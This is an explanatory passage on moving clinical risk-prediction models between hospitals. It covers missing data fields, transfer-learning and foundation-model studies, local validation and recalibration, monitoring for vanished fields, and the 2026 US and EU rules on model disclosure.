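*A study in transfer learning* (Wiens, Guttag and Horvitz, 2014) dealt directly with hospitals that record different fields. It used 132,853 admissions to three hospitals in one American health system to predict which patients would test positive for *Clostridium difficile*, a bowel infection that often spreads in hospitals. The three hospitals shared only 256 of the 578 yes-or-no predictors. Hospital C alone had another 177, including 95 for drugs that patients took at home and 62 for wards and rooms.

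To build a model for hospital C, the team used only the fields that C records. If another hospital lacked one of those fields, they entered zero for its patients. They then fitted one logistic regression to the patients from all the hospitals. A field that is zero for all of a hospital's patients adds nothing to their log-odds, so the field's weight comes from the hospitals that record it.

The team trained on one year's admissions and tested on the next. The table gives AUROCs.

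| Hospital | Own data only | Other two hospitals' data only | All data, including its own fields | All data, 256 shared fields only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (about 180 beds) | 0.775 | 0.824 | 0.824 | 0.818 |
| B (about 250 beds) | 0.811 | 0.791 | 0.822 | 0.795 |
| C (over 900 beds) | 0.814 | 0.743 | 0.811 | 0.766 |

Combining all the data was best or within 0.003 of the best at every hospital. Hospital A, which had only 82 infections to train on, gained most from outside data, while Hospital C, which had 426, gained nothing.

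To separate the value of fields from other differences, the study also refitted the model without hospital C's own fields, keeping the same training and test patients. The model's AUROC fell from 0.814 to 0.776. This loss of 0.038 is close to the average loss Rockenschaub and colleagues found when intensive care models moved between hospitals.

Entering zeros for missing fields means that a shared field, such as diabetes, has the same weight for patients with a list of home drugs and patients without one, although the best weight may differ between the two groups. The results don't isolate this effect. The three hospitals also belonged to one organisation, so their shared fields probably matched better than those of unrelated hospitals would.

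### Continuing the training of a shared model

Guo, Fries and colleagues (2024), in *A multi-center study on the adaptability of a shared foundation model*, tested a model trained on the records of 2.57 million Stanford patients. They applied it to data from the children's hospital in Toronto and the Boston hospital behind MIMIC, both in OMOP form. They left the Stanford model unchanged in one version and continued its training on local histories in another, again by predicting each patient's next event. Both versions also needed a local logistic regression for each of eight outcomes.

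| Model | Mean AUROC in Toronto | Mean AUROC in Boston |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting on local data | 0.855 | 0.807 |
| Stanford model, unchanged | 0.880 | 0.828 |
| Stanford model, training continued locally | 0.901 | 0.848 |
| Foundation model trained only on local data | About 0.90 | About 0.85 |

The unchanged model's lead over gradient boosting could be due to chance, but the lead after continued training was statistically significant. With 10% of the Toronto training data or 40% of the Boston data, continued training matched a foundation model trained entirely on local data. Those subsets still contain on the order of 100,000 patients, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that some institutions lack the resources for it.

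The need for known outcomes fell much further. After continued training, 128 labelled patients per outcome were enough to match gradient boosting trained on all the local data. But up to half of the 128 had the outcome, and cases of rare outcomes take time to collect. In Toronto, 0.9% of admissions led to a dangerously high potassium level, so collecting 64 cases would take about 7,000 admissions. The team also used a larger labelled set to tune the models.

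Choosing so many patients with the outcome makes the raw risks far too high, so the team corrected them:

corrected risk = p / (p + (1 − p) × (1 − r) / r)

In this formula, p is the raw risk and r is the actual rate of the outcome. If r is 3%, a raw risk of 50% becomes 3%. Applying the formula is equivalent to resetting the model's intercept.

Continued training did not restore events whose codes were missing from the Stanford vocabulary. The adapted model processed 51% fewer events in Toronto and 31% fewer in Boston than the local foundation models. The study did not test how well continued training adjusts to the loss of a single field. Continued training should help, because the model trains on histories without that field, but the size of the benefit is unknown.

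### A separate model for each hospital

Sun, Depraetere and colleagues (2021), in *A scalable approach for developing clinical risk prediction applications in different hospitals*, transferred the training program rather than a trained model. Each of four German hospitals exported its data into tables with fixed names. A tool then checked the data for abnormalities, trained new models for delirium, sepsis and acute kidney injury, and tested whether they met set criteria. The team calls this "calibration", but it is complete retraining. Nobody had to map laboratory codes between hospitals, because each model was trained on its own hospital's codes.

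Hospital K, a small psychiatric hospital, had no medication data or vital signs in its electronic records. These are the AUROCs at the end of the admission day:

| Hospital | Delirium | Sepsis | Kidney injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| H | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| K (no drugs or vital signs) | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| N | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.84 |

Hospital K did better than hospital H on all three, so the process can produce a working model without those fields. They may have mattered little to these models. When the team hid vital signs at the other hospitals, the AUROC at discharge fell by at most 0.003. Hiding laboratory results lowered it by 0.04 to 0.09 for sepsis, so a hospital without a laboratory feed would be much worse off.

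The team also tested the development hospital's delirium model at hospital H without retraining it. On the admission day, its AUROC was 0.62, compared with 0.75 for the local model. By discharge, the gap was smaller, with 0.94 for the transferred model and 0.98 for the local one. The program discards any value that did not occur in training, so unfamiliar codes probably account for part of the loss.

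These models need one more adjustment before anyone reads their scores as risks, because half of the training records came from patients with the disease. The software labels scores above 0.75 "high risk", but if the true rate of disease is 3% and the scores are otherwise accurate, a score of 0.75 corresponds to a risk of about 8.5%. All four hospitals used record software from Dedalus, the company that built the tool, so a hospital with other software might find the export harder.

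### One shared model or many local ones

Sample size is the main argument for sharing. Wiens and colleagues note that more than half of American hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, which means fewer than 8,000 admissions a year. If 1% of patients have the outcome, such a hospital has fewer than 80 cases a year, too few to develop most new models.

Sharing a model also makes hospitals' results comparable. Health systems use models of intensive care deaths to judge whether a unit has more deaths than its patients' illnesses would explain, and this requires every unit to use the same model. A missing field can make this comparison misleading. In the lactate example, the unadapted model gave an O/E ratio of 3.4, which would wrongly suggest that the hospital had far more sepsis than expected.

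A local model can use fields that other hospitals don't record and reflect local habits. At hospital C, a shared model restricted to common fields had an AUROC about 0.05 lower than the hospital's own model. More data from other hospitals doesn't always make up for the lack of local data. In a further test by Wiens and colleagues, a model trained on 5,000 local admissions did better than one trained on 10,000 outside admissions at hospitals B and C, but not at A.

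It is harder to judge whether local or shared models take less upkeep. If four hospitals each use three local models, there are twelve models to test and monitor. A shared model needs only one update, but each hospital still has to maintain its own map to the model's fields, and a faulty update affects every hospital at once.

The German team moved one hospital's model without adapting it, while Johnson and colleagues recalibrated a model trained on many hospitals. Their results are therefore not directly comparable, although the German result seems to favour local models and the eICU result shared ones. For most hospitals, adapting a shared model to local data looks like the better choice. A hospital with many cases and valuable data fields of its own has good reason to train its own model.

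### Why an earlier validation is not enough

Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) argue in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that a good result at one hospital applies only to that place and time. Patients differ between hospitals, staff measure predictors and outcomes differently, and both change over the years. They cite a model that predicts death from COVID-19, which was tested on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. The spread of results suggests that in a new group its C-statistic could be anywhere from 0.63 to 0.87, and its ratio of observed to expected deaths (O/E) anywhere from 0.23 to 1.89.

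EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths after heart surgery, shows how a model's calibration can worsen over time. In a British and Irish study covering 2001 to 2011, the actual death rate fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, while the predicted rate rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. The C-statistic did not steadily decline, so a hospital that monitored only how well the model ranked patients by risk would have missed the problem. Recalibration is well suited to correcting this kind of error.

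Van Calster and colleagues accept that hospitals can use a model even if no amount of testing is enough. They recommend testing it locally first, then monitoring it and updating it when necessary. Good results at dozens of hospitals make failure at the next one less likely, but they don't show whether that hospital has a lactate field.

### Comparing the model's fields with live data

The local check should start with a list of the model's predictors, including each one's code, unit and time window. For each predictor, the hospital then counts how many patients have a value at the moment of prediction. It should do this in the live feed as well as in its research database, because the two can differ. These figures are invented:

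| Data item | Development data | Local research database | Local live feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure | 98% | 97% | 96% |
| Lactate within six hours | 62% | 55% | 0% |
| Antibiotic orders linked to a stay | 95% | 90% | 31% |

This model would perform well in a test on the research database but not as well on the wards. Yes-or-no predictors need a different check, since a missing diagnosis looks like a "no". The hospital can compare the share of its patients who have each diagnosis with the share in the development data, and ask about any large difference.

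SMART Health IT's *CumulusQ*, a set of open-source tools, can do some of this counting for FHIR data. It measures data quality without first converting the records. ONC and ARPA-H, an American agency for health research, fund it. Its measures build on those of All of Us, a large American research programme, and resemble the checks that OMOP sites already use. A hospital can run it on files from a bulk export or as part of Cumulus, a network in which each site analyses its own de-identified data.

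CumulusQ describes the data as well as giving pass-or-fail results, so that users can judge whether the data suit a given purpose. One sample chart counts patients by year of birth and has a spike at 1940. Such a spike could come from a placeholder date, like the made-up birthdays in Germany, and the records with that date might still all be valid FHIR.

The current version covers the data elements in Version 1 of USCDI, while certification now requires Version 3. SMART Health IT says users can adapt the measures. A hospital would need to adapt them for a sepsis model, because a count of all laboratory results can look adequate even when lactate is missing. An export also contains the data the hospital can release in bulk, which may differ from the data the live interface sends to the model. Rosenau's validation program for German hospitals had a similar limit.

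### Silent running and local calibration

In a silent run, the model computes risks from live data but nobody on the wards sees them. This tests the data feed and the model together, without the scores influencing the outcomes. Once doctors act on the scores, they prevent some of the predicted cases, so a correct model appears to overpredict. If it correctly predicts 100 cases and early treatment prevents 20, the observed-to-expected (O/E) ratio is 0.8 instead of 1.

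The hospital then compares the predicted risks with the outcomes, filling in missing values the same way it will in daily use. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of at least 100 to 200 cases. If 3% of patients develop sepsis, the hospital needs about 3,300 patients to get 100 cases. Hospital A in the infection study had 82 cases one year and 94 the next, so it would need more than a year. A smaller test can still reveal large errors. With 25 cases, the margin of error on the O/E ratio is about 40%, which is small enough to detect a ratio of 3.4.

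### When to withhold a score

A hospital also needs a rule for patients whose data are incomplete. For the sepsis model, it might use the full version when there is a lactate result, a version fitted without lactate when there is none, and no score when both lactate and blood pressure are missing. The hospital should base this rule on the local test, by measuring how well each version performs for patients with the corresponding data missing.

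Withholding a score when data are missing can leave patients with sepsis unscored. At the four health systems where Wong and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis model, 10 to 30% of sepsis cases began before the blood count that the score needs. Staff should see "no score, blood count missing" instead of a blank, which they could mistake for low risk. The hospital should also track which patients go without a score, in case they are mostly people with poor access to tests.

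### Fields that vanish after an update

A field that passed every check can disappear when a vendor updates the record software or a laboratory renames a test. A daily count of patients with a value in that field shows the loss almost at once, much sooner than outcomes do. Suppose 200 patients a day get a score and 60% of them normally have a lactate result. The expected count is 120, with a standard deviation of about 7, so a count below 100 would almost never happen by chance. Weekends may differ, so it is safer to compare each day with the same day of the week.

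Counting recorded values won't detect a change of unit, because the values are still recorded. Tracking the median would detect it, since the median would rise about ninefold if the laboratory switched lactate to milligrams per decilitre. If either check signals a problem, the hospital can use the version without lactate for all patients until someone finds the cause. If a field is no longer recorded at all, this version must be the submodel fitted on all development patients, whether or not they had the test.

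### Disclosure rules in December 2026

All these checks depend on knowing what the model uses. Vendors in the United States have had to disclose part of this since January 2025. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), vendors of certified record software with a predictive tool had to give users 31 "source attributes". These covered who built and paid for the tool, its intended use, known risks, training data, validation and maintenance. None of them is a full table of predictors with codes and units, which a receiving hospital needs first. *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026), by the law firm Covington, explains that the duty applied only to tools supplied as part of certified software, so it did not cover a model that a hospital built itself.

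This requirement is about to end. ONC proposed to "fully remove" what it calls the AI model card requirements, and the final rule does so (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*), although ONC scaled back much of the wider proposal (Landi, 2026, *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*). Most of the rule takes effect on 28 December 2026 and the rest on 1 January 2027 (Government Accountability Office, *Department of Health and Human Services*), so the disclosure duty is still formally in force in early December.

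According to the law firm Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*, ONC made the proposal because model cards had not been shown to be clinically useful and because White House policy is to deregulate AI. Doctors may well have had little use for the model cards at the bedside, but the staff who install and test a model need the information more. From January, a hospital that wants this information should require it in the contract.

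The European Health Data Space regulation has been in force in the European Union since March 2025, but most of its duties start later. Under the adopted text, the rules for exchanging patient summaries and electronic prescriptions apply from March 2029, and those for laboratory results and discharge reports apply from March 2031. Hospitals must also make many kinds of data available for research, including the training and testing of algorithms, from March 2029. The regulation covers the exchange and reuse of records and does not require hospitals to take additional measurements, such as lactate.
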